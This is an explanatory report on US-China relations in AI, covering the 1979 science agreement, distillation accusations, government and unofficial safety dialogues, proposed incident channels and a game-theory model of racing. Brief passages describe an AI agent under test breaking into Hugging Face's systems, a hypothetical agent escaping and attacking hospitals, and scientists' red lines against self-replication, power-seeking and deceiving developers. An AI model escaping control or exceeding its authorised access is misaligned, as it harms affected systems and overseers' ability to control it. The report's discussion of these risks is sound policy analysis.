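By then the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. It kept its position after the apology and said it would not count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when assessing scientists' work. One Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his colleagues would not submit papers because doing so might look politically incorrect and damage their careers. Chinese scientific bodies also asked the organisers of domestic conferences how their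 events could become more competitive.

### The Science and Technology Agreement

On 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations, President Jimmy Carter and China's leader Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. It was the first major agreement between the two governments and was partly intended to counter Soviet influence. The agreement sets common terms, such as who owns research results, under which government agencies can make their own arrangements. It does not itself fund or require any research. The Congressional Research Service counted about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion.

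A joint study under the agreement ran for decades and helped prevent millions of birth defects, according to CSIS, and cooperation on monitoring influenza improved the seasonal vaccine. Critics reply that China has at times withheld flu strains needed for those vaccines. They also point out that in 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to the agreement's projects, which China had exploited commercially with no benefit to the United States.

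The two governments had usually renewed the agreement for about five years at a time. When it was due to expire in August 2023, they extended it for only six months to negotiate new terms, and in February 2024 they extended it for another six. It lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December, they signed a protocol in Beijing that amended the agreement and extended it for five years from the day it had lapsed.

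The agreement's new text is much narrower than the old one, which encouraged cooperation between universities and in every field of scholarship, including the humanities. It now covers only work between the two governments on basic research in the natural sciences. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) lists climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality among the permitted subjects. The agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, semiconductors and quantum computing.

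American negotiators also obtained some protections for researchers. Neither government may arbitrarily detain people taking part in joint work or stop them from leaving the country. A new annex covers openness and the exchange of government data.

The exclusion of AI mainly affects government laboratories and agencies. It does not stop an American professor from writing a paper with a Chinese colleague, since university researchers never needed permission under the agreement. Public descriptions of the text mention no exception for AI safety, so agencies would probably need a separate arrangement for joint research on it.

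The agreement is in force until August 2029, but it does not seem to have led to much new work. CSIS described cooperation between the two governments as "highly constrained" in 2025 and did not expect this to change soon. In April 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an inquiry into the sub-agreements because no central office tracks what federal agencies have agreed with China. The committee asked the State Department whether it had any system for doing so. Congress is partly responsible for this gap because in 2016 it repealed a requirement for a report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military.

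The committee's letter also says, citing the Congressional Research Service, that the US collaborates more with China than it does under its other science agreements. The research service counted co-authored papers, most of which come from universities and have little to do with government sub-agreements.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft opened a research laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing in 1998. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The laboratory gave Microsoft access to Chinese talent and let Chinese researchers do well-paid work on advanced problems without emigrating.

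Its best-known result came in 2015, when a team led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks. A neural network processes data through a series of layers, and researchers had found that adding too many layers made a network harder to train and less accurate. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the block only has to learn a correction, and information can pass through many blocks without getting lost. Most American and Chinese large language models use the same idea.

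Former employees also helped build China's own industry. Wang Jian left the laboratory for Alibaba and founded its cloud business. Tang Xiaoou, who had led one of the laboratory's research groups, co-founded the facial-recognition company SenseTime, which is now on the Entity List. Opponents of such laboratories can cite SenseTime, though supporters can point to the laboratory's work on residual networks.

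Chinese companies gradually took Microsoft Research Asia's place in Chinese research. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, at the conferences it studied, Microsoft Research Asia had more joint papers with universities than any other company in 2017, but Alibaba had taken first place by 2019.

Microsoft has kept its Beijing laboratory but restricted its work. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that the company had barred researchers there from working on quantum computing and facial recognition, and would not hire students from universities with ties to China's military. Microsoft had also opened a branch in Vancouver, where researchers could use technology unavailable to them in Beijing. An American company would find it hard to start a similar laboratory today, partly because the US investment rules cover new AI ventures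 in China.

### American companies' bans on Chinese customers

OpenAI has never officially offered its services in China, but Chinese developers could use its models through its API until July 2024, when the company began blocking access from China. Chinese AI companies responded by offering discounts and free help to developers who wanted to switch.

Anthropic went further in September 2025 by refusing to serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other excluded countries. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore cannot use Claude. Anthropic argued that such companies could be legally required to share data or cooperate with Chinese intelligence services. The ban's ownership test is similar to the one in the government's affiliates rule, but unlike that rule, the ban is still in force.

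China would keep out most American AI services even if they were offered there. Companies need official approval to offer chatbots to the Chinese public, and the government blocks ChatGPT. Chinese users who want American models often rely on software that hides their location, or on resellers with accounts abroad. Resellers also make it difficult for American companies to know who is using their models and for what.

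### Accusations of copying

Companies routinely use distillation, training one model on another's answers, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of use.

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

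The US government then took up the complaint. On 21 July 2026, Bessent said the government was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones, and that it did not condone intellectual property theft. Asia Times also reported that the United States might impose sanctions on Moonshot for distilling Anthropic's Fable.

When DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in Nature in September 2025, it denied the accusation, saying it had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1 could have learned from them indirectly. This explanation is plausible because such text is common online, but outsiders cannot check it without the training data.

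Chinese state media have treated the accusations as a sign of American weakness. A Global Times commentary of 26 July said that Chinese models now competed directly with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that "the United States' panic makes sense". This does not answer the charge, because a competitive model can still be partly copied. Critics of the American companies make a better argument by pointing out that these companies trained their own models on books and articles without asking the authors.

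Records of suspicious accounts can support the accusation that someone collected answers on a large scale, but they cannot show how much the resulting model gained. The number of answers is a poor guide to that gain. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one late stage of training R1, so even 150,000 well-chosen answers could be useful. But distillation does not replace the rest of the work, such as the long training run behind V3, and Asia Times goes too far in suggesting that Chinese firms have turned to distillation instead of building models from scratch.

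Collecting a model's answers through false accounts breaks a contract and may also break the law. It may not be theft of intellectual property, because US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and the answers may not qualify. An American company would also find it hard to enforce a judgment against a developer in Beijing.

AI companies have therefore relied mostly on technical defences. They look for accounts that send unusual patterns of questions, and some show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, since the full text would be more useful for training a competing model. Hiding the full text also prevents honest researchers from studying how the model reached its answer. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be a main subject when Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026.

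## Government and unofficial talks on AI since 2023

American and Chinese officials are publicly known to have held formal talks on AI only twice since 2023, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at several summits. The two governments have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and on plans for a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Scientists and former officials from the two countries have met more often and agreed on much more, but they cannot bind their governments.

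### Bletchley Park and Woodside

Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 despite objections from some British politicians. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo represented the United States.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to support shared scientific research on the risks and to meet again. The declaration did not require any government or company to act on a particular model.

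Wu told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI. BIS had tightened its chip rules two weeks earlier, and the remark was also a complaint about American policy. On the second day the United States, Britain and several allies agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. China took no part in that agreement, but it nominated an expert to advise on the international scientific report that the summit commissioned. Chinese officials attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not sign the ministers' statement.

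After Biden and Xi met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, the White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to set up a dialogue. The South China Morning Post had reported before the meeting that they would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such promise. Xi also complained at the meeting about export controls and investment limits. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Bangkok and agreed to hold the first round of talks that spring.

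### The Geneva talks

The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology, led the American side. Their Chinese counterpart, Yang Tao, instead managed relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His delegation included officials responsible for science, industry and internet regulation.

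American officials wanted to use the meeting to explain their view of AI's risks and hear China's. They told reporters beforehand that they were not looking for joint research and would not negotiate over export controls. Chinese officials wanted to discuss those controls, and wanted the United Nations to be the main place for making international rules on AI.

Each government published its own short account instead of a joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its officials had taken a stern position on American restrictions. Both called the talks constructive but announced no date for another round.

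Some cooperation continued at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so supporting them required very little of either government. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August, Chinese officials listed a second round of the AI dialogue among the meetings still to be arranged, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

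### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and had said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly.

The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment about nuclear weapons in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China had not done so before Lima, so the statement was a real change in its public position, although neither the United States nor China had shown any sign of planning to let a computer launch a nuclear missile.

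The statement on human control covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could still order a launch because an AI system mistook a flock of birds or a satellite launch for incoming missiles. The statement does not limit the use of AI in early warning, in tracking an enemy's submarines or in recommending targets, and the governments did not define human control or say how either could check that the other maintained it. It is also not a treaty, so a later president could drop it without breaking any law.

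### More than two years without official AI talks

The next official talks on AI began 28 months after Geneva. The American election explains some of the delay. Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a different policy, and the two governments spent much of that year fighting over tariffs, chips and rare earths.

The two countries continued to take separate positions on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States refused to sign. In July the White House published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later China published its own plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai.

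According to the Chinese account, AI came up again when Trump and Xi met in Busan that October. Xi named it as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, alongside fighting telephone fraud and infectious diseases. The White House's summary covered trade and fentanyl but did not mention cooperation on AI.

### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in almost nine years. He and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and Trump invited Xi to visit Washington that autumn.

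On the flight home from the Beijing summit, Trump told reporters that limits on AI and sales of Nvidia's H200 chips had both been on the agenda. The Next Web interpreted his remarks more as a signal about procedure than as an announcement of policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had a direct financial interest in the chip sales, was also in Beijing for the summit.

The governments also agreed on a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the board was meant for "non-sensitive goods", which left AI, advanced chips and export controls for some other forum. Chinese commentators were more hopeful. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described the summit as a move towards more practical discussion of AI. Officials held the next talks four months later.

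### The New York talks

Reuters reported on 4 September that the two governments were preparing to discuss AI safety later that month. The talks would be their first formal ones on AI in Trump's second term, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. When asked about this three days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two countries were in communication about AI.

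The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. Their staff continued the talks on Monday. The agenda included AI, tariffs and other trade matters.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told reporters that the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other, and described the proposal as a means of communication, not a treaty. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the United States also wanted to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

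Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen. The United States had taken the same position before Geneva, although it had since bargained with other technology controls in trade talks.

China said very little about the meeting at first. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. The official account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention Bessent's proposal. According to a Phoenix Television report on 21 September, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline for AI incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. China did not confirm the agreement on a communication channel until the end of that week.

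Trade negotiators led the 2026 talks in New York, whereas security officials and diplomats had led the 2024 talks in Geneva. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 8 October, a reporter asked Mao, the foreign ministry spokesperson, when the next round would be and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn, which implies that the foreign ministry was not in charge.

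An advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that Bessent and He already meet often and have their presidents' attention. But it also makes it easier for a dispute over tariffs or minerals to interrupt the work on AI.

### The Washington summit and the new dialogue

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements differed in small but informative ways.

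| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

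The American name for the dialogue is misleading. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not confined to systems that exceed human ability. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. Within a day, however, Chinese officials and state media had used "AI" instead in English, including in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

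Both announcements use the word "next," which implies that the New York talks counted as the first exchange. But China had already called the Geneva talks the two governments' first dialogue on AI.

At the summit, the governments also said they would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it could matter if a military AI system caused an accident. China's one-page statement gave few details.

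Washington and Beijing disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add new limits on AI because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

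A fuller Chinese view came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which often carries the views of Chinese negotiators. In *What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?* (2026), it cited a person close to the Chinese negotiating team who said that there had been too little time in September and that the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. It listed three:

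- a shared way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents
- a wider discussion in which more countries take part

The third aim conflicts directly with Kratsios's position. The first two do not, and the incident channel can hardly work without them.

### How an incident channel could work

Such a channel is meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's computers and began hacking into American hospitals. US officials might trace the intrusion to China and conclude that the Chinese government had ordered it. A prompt warning from Beijing could correct that mistake and include technical details that would help the hospitals block the agent. The same would apply if an American system got loose in China.

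For a warning channel to work, the governments have to decide in advance which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what facts each warning must contain, and which office can receive it at any hour. The threshold for reporting has to be high enough to exclude minor software faults, or officials would soon ignore the channel, but low enough that warnings arrive before a catastrophe. Yuyuan Tantian raised most of these points and also asked what should happen if a government fails to report.

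The governments had not publicly answered these questions by mid-November. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

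A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer parallel to the plan than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which some American officials and journalists compared it to. In the agreement, the two countries promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. They later set up centres in both capitals, staffed day and night, to exchange notifications in standard formats, so each government knew what a message meant and who would read it.

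The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call during the balloon dispute of 2023. Such a link helps in a crisis only if the officials at the other end are willing and authorised to answer.

The incident channel also helps only after something has gone wrong. In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri called it a good first step and argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. American officials had planned for part of that discussion. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and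 competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

### Shenzhen and the November session

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Their governments agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described friendly public gestures and unresolved arguments about chips.

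In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, prevent risks from AI and always keep it under human control. Trump told the leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible, since two governments can coordinate on safety without creating global rules, but Trump's public remarks were mainly about what he would not accept.

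Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reported. Neither government included this agreement in a written statement. Xi's remark about human control was general and did not mention armed forces.

Without a text, it is hard to tell what the presidents agreed. Bessent first said the agreement applied to any military decision, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that a human being must be involved before any major operation is launched. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last would allow the drone to choose as long as a person had ordered the operation. The difference matters because armed forces in both countries are developing weapons that can select targets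 themselves.

There are other reasons for caution about Bessent's account. Both governments had declined to sign a declaration on the responsible use of military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Bessent was also presenting the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He may have reported the conversation accurately, but China has not publicly committed to what he described. The Lima statement is narrower but much firmer, because both governments published it.

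It is not clear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there. But neither government is known to have published a date, a list of participants or an account of a separate session. Bessent's reported remarks after the trip covered military decisions and chips, but not model testing or a meeting of the new dialogue. The caption to Abiri's 24 November article still described the session as scheduled for that month.

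The White House had promised only an "exchange" by November, so it could say that the presidents' conversation kept that promise. But the presidents would have had little time to define a serious AI incident in an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. Chinese negotiators had reportedly wanted to settle specific problems, and the session they described probably did not happen in Shenzhen, unless officials held it privately.

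The incident channel is also best described as planned. The governments have agreed to create it, but by early December they had not announced that it was open, named the offices that would run it or reported any use of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce progress.

### Comparing the two governments' accounts

Each government reports these meetings selectively. In 2024 both published complaints in their accounts of the Geneva talks. In 2026 the public tone was warmer, and the two sides' accounts differed mainly in how much they disclosed.

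| Meeting | What American officials reported | What Chinese officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Need for government talks on the risks of advanced AI | Agreement to establish a dialogue; complaints about export controls |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objections to US restrictions; support for a leading UN role |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same |
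| New York, September 2026 | A proposal for incident alerts, then an agreement on a hotline | A discussion of AI, with no details |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same, under a different name |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call to prevent risks and keep AI under human control |

Wording that appears in both governments' accounts is the best evidence of a real agreement, because officials must have negotiated it beforehand. By that standard, the firm results of three years of official talks are the Lima sentence and the Washington plan for a dialogue and a channel. Bessent's 21 September claim about the hotline did not appear in both accounts until five days later. His claim about military decisions had not appeared in both by early December, though it still may.

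In 2026, American officials talked more freely than Chinese officials, often in television interviews, which made the meetings sound more productive than they do in the documents. Chinese officials usually waited for an approved text before commenting. Their silence after New York did not mean they had rejected Bessent's proposal, and their silence after Shenzhen does not necessarily mean a refusal either.

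### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Unofficial meetings continued throughout the gap in official talks. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum organises with partners in several countries. The participants are mainly senior scientists. They have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. Yao won the Turing Award in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. The participants agreed on a public statement at each of the first four meetings.

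| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should register the most powerful models; developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross five "red lines" |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require evidence of safety and fund research on verification |
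| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a system is safe before deploying it; countries should agree on red lines that can be checked |

The Beijing statement is the most concrete and sets five red lines. It says an AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek to increase its own power improperly, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities. The scientists said governments would need to require registration of powerful models, and developers would need better tests to show that a model does not cross the red lines.

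These statements go much further than anything the governments have signed, partly because the organisers invite people who take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Many American and Chinese researchers do not share that concern. The scientists who take part can also propose spending a third of research budgets on safety without having to explain to shareholders or generals why a rival might get ahead.

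The meetings have still shown that experts can agree on the technical problem despite the political distance between the two countries. In March 2024, Hinton and Yao accepted the same description of a dangerous model. Two months later, officials held talks in Geneva but did not produce even a joint summary.

American policy has made some of these contacts more awkward. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is now on the Entity List, helped organise the March 2024 meeting. Contact with its researchers is still legal, but many universities and companies would now ask a lawyer first.

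AI companies have held unofficial talks too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the meetings, and American, British and Chinese officials knew about them.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It began before the chip controls and has continued through Trump's first term, Biden's term and into Trump's second. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it initially.

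This group is smaller and quieter than the scientists' meetings, and it focuses more on war than on runaway AI. Participants include former military officers and diplomats. They have worked through hypothetical incidents, such as an encounter between autonomous military systems, and asked how each government would interpret them. In essays published in 2020, Allen and Fu discussed putting some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and keeping humans responsible for how the weapons are used.

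The participants found early on that American and Chinese experts often used the same word for different things, so they compiled a glossary of AI terms, which the two institutions published in 2024. This work is slow, but a warning about a "loss of control" would be dangerous if the two governments understood the phrase differently. Officials would have to do similar work to produce a shared classification of risks, which is Yuyuan Tantian's first aim for the official dialogue.

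Brookings has also tried to help the new official talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on an October discussion at Brookings, two weeks after the Washington summit, about practical steps the governments could take.

### Whether unofficial talks influenced governments

Direct evidence of influence is scarce, partly because participants in unofficial talks usually promise not to reveal who said what. There are three kinds of indirect evidence, none of them conclusive.

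First, participants in the unofficial talks had contact with officials. Fu Ying had a long career in government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has signed statements from the scientists' dialogues, chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were present at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, which it described as tacit approval. Bengio leads the international scientific report that began at Bletchley. When Yuyuan Tantian wrote about the prospects for the November session, it interviewed central participants in unofficial US-Chinese talks and people close to the negotiations. Officials therefore had ample opportunity to hear the participants' ideas, and some evidently wanted to hear them.

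Official agreements also resemble earlier unofficial proposals, but the ideas had other sources too. The Brookings and Tsinghua group had discussed human control over military AI for years before Lima. However, the United States, Britain and France made their nuclear commitment in 2022 and pressed China to follow, which is enough to explain the Lima sentence. The scientists in Venice recommended incident reporting between countries two years before Bessent proposed it in New York, but incident alerts are a standard tool of arms control, and Bessent's advisers could have taken the idea from the Cold War.

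Timing is the weakest evidence that unofficial talks influenced governments. The Ditchley Park statement came out the day before the Bletchley summit opened, after diplomats had already negotiated most of the summit's declaration. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 came out at the same time as China's global governance plan, too late to have shaped it.

The governments have also ignored most of what the scientists asked for. Neither requires developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and they have not agreed on red lines for AI systems or on a joint register of powerful models. If unofficial talks strongly influenced policy, some of these proposals should have appeared in official texts by now.

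The unofficial talks more plausibly helped the two governments prepare. When the governments returned to AI in September 2026, both had experts who knew their counterparts, had argued over definitions and had seen which proposals the other side found acceptable. That would have made it quicker to agree on an incident channel once Trump and Xi wanted one. It did not make them want one any sooner, since the unofficial talks continued throughout the 28 months in which the governments held no formal talks on AI.

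## Why shared concerns have produced so little agreement

American and Chinese officials worry about many of the same dangers from AI, but in three years of talks their governments have agreed only on one sentence about nuclear weapons and on plans for a dialogue and an incident channel. Each government fears falling behind if it alone holds back. They also disagree about whether the talks should cover chip controls, and people in each country suspect that the other side's safety proposals are meant to help it win the competition.

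### How far the concerns overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They read the documents line by line in the original languages, marked 430 passages about particular risks or remedies, and judged how closely the two countries' views matched on each subject. They called the overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if the views had something in common but differed in important ways, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

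| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; testing of models, including simulated attacks |
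| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs such as data and computing; liability; pilot schemes |

The overlap was at least moderate for every major risk except privacy. There was less agreement on what to do about the risks.

Even a moderate overlap leaves room for large differences. American officials worried that AI would make building a chemical weapon easier than an ordinary internet search would. A research institute linked to the Chinese government also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass a test for forbidden words and still help a skilled chemist, so both countries could report testing for chemical risks without having measured the same thing. Siddiqui and colleagues also found some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control,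 but Americans discussed this much more.

The study has several limitations. Two researchers graded each case of overlap separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often the graders agreed, so readers cannot tell how much the results depend on personal judgement. Companies produced 48% of the Chinese passages and only 12% of the American ones, so the study partly compares Chinese companies with the US government. Much of the American material came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

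More recent statements suggest that Chinese leaders now take loss of control more seriously. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" and set up systems for early warning and emergency response. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) identifies safety as one of the speech's four main themes. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the AI dialogue with Brookings. In June, Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao describes them as mainly about cyberattacks, malicious use and national security, and says they encourage testing of the most advanced models. By this account, the American texts put more weight on people misusing AI than on AI escaping human control.

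That summer, an OpenAI agent being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave both governments a concrete example of the danger. Xiao reports that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) helped contain it. In September, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*.

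### Why each side might race anyway

A simple game shows how two governments can both want a safer outcome and still fail to reach it. Each chooses to restrain its development of the most powerful AI or race ahead. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each government.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 1 each |

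Suppose the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can race to develop AI or hold back, and higher scores mean better outcomes. If China holds back, the United States scores 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and score 1 when they could each have scored 3. Reassurance does not help in this model, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

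Fear of accidents can change the result. Suppose leaders think that racing ahead alone could produce an AI system they cannot control, and this lowers the value of being the only racer from 4 to 2. A government that expects its rival to restrain now prefers to restrain too, because 3 is more than 2. A government that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, because 1 is more than 0. The best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other side will restrain:

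Expected value of restraining = 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Expected value of racing = 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraining is better if 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p, the chance that the rival also restrains, is more than 50%. At 60%, restraining is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40%, restraining is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. Talks can make a difference in this version because a government that becomes more confident that its rival will restrain may change its choice.

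American leaders' remarks fit both versions. In July 2026 Trump said of AI, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win", as Asia Times reported. A leader who believes that will put a high value on racing alone. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was in effect putting p close to zero, and a government that believes this races in either version.

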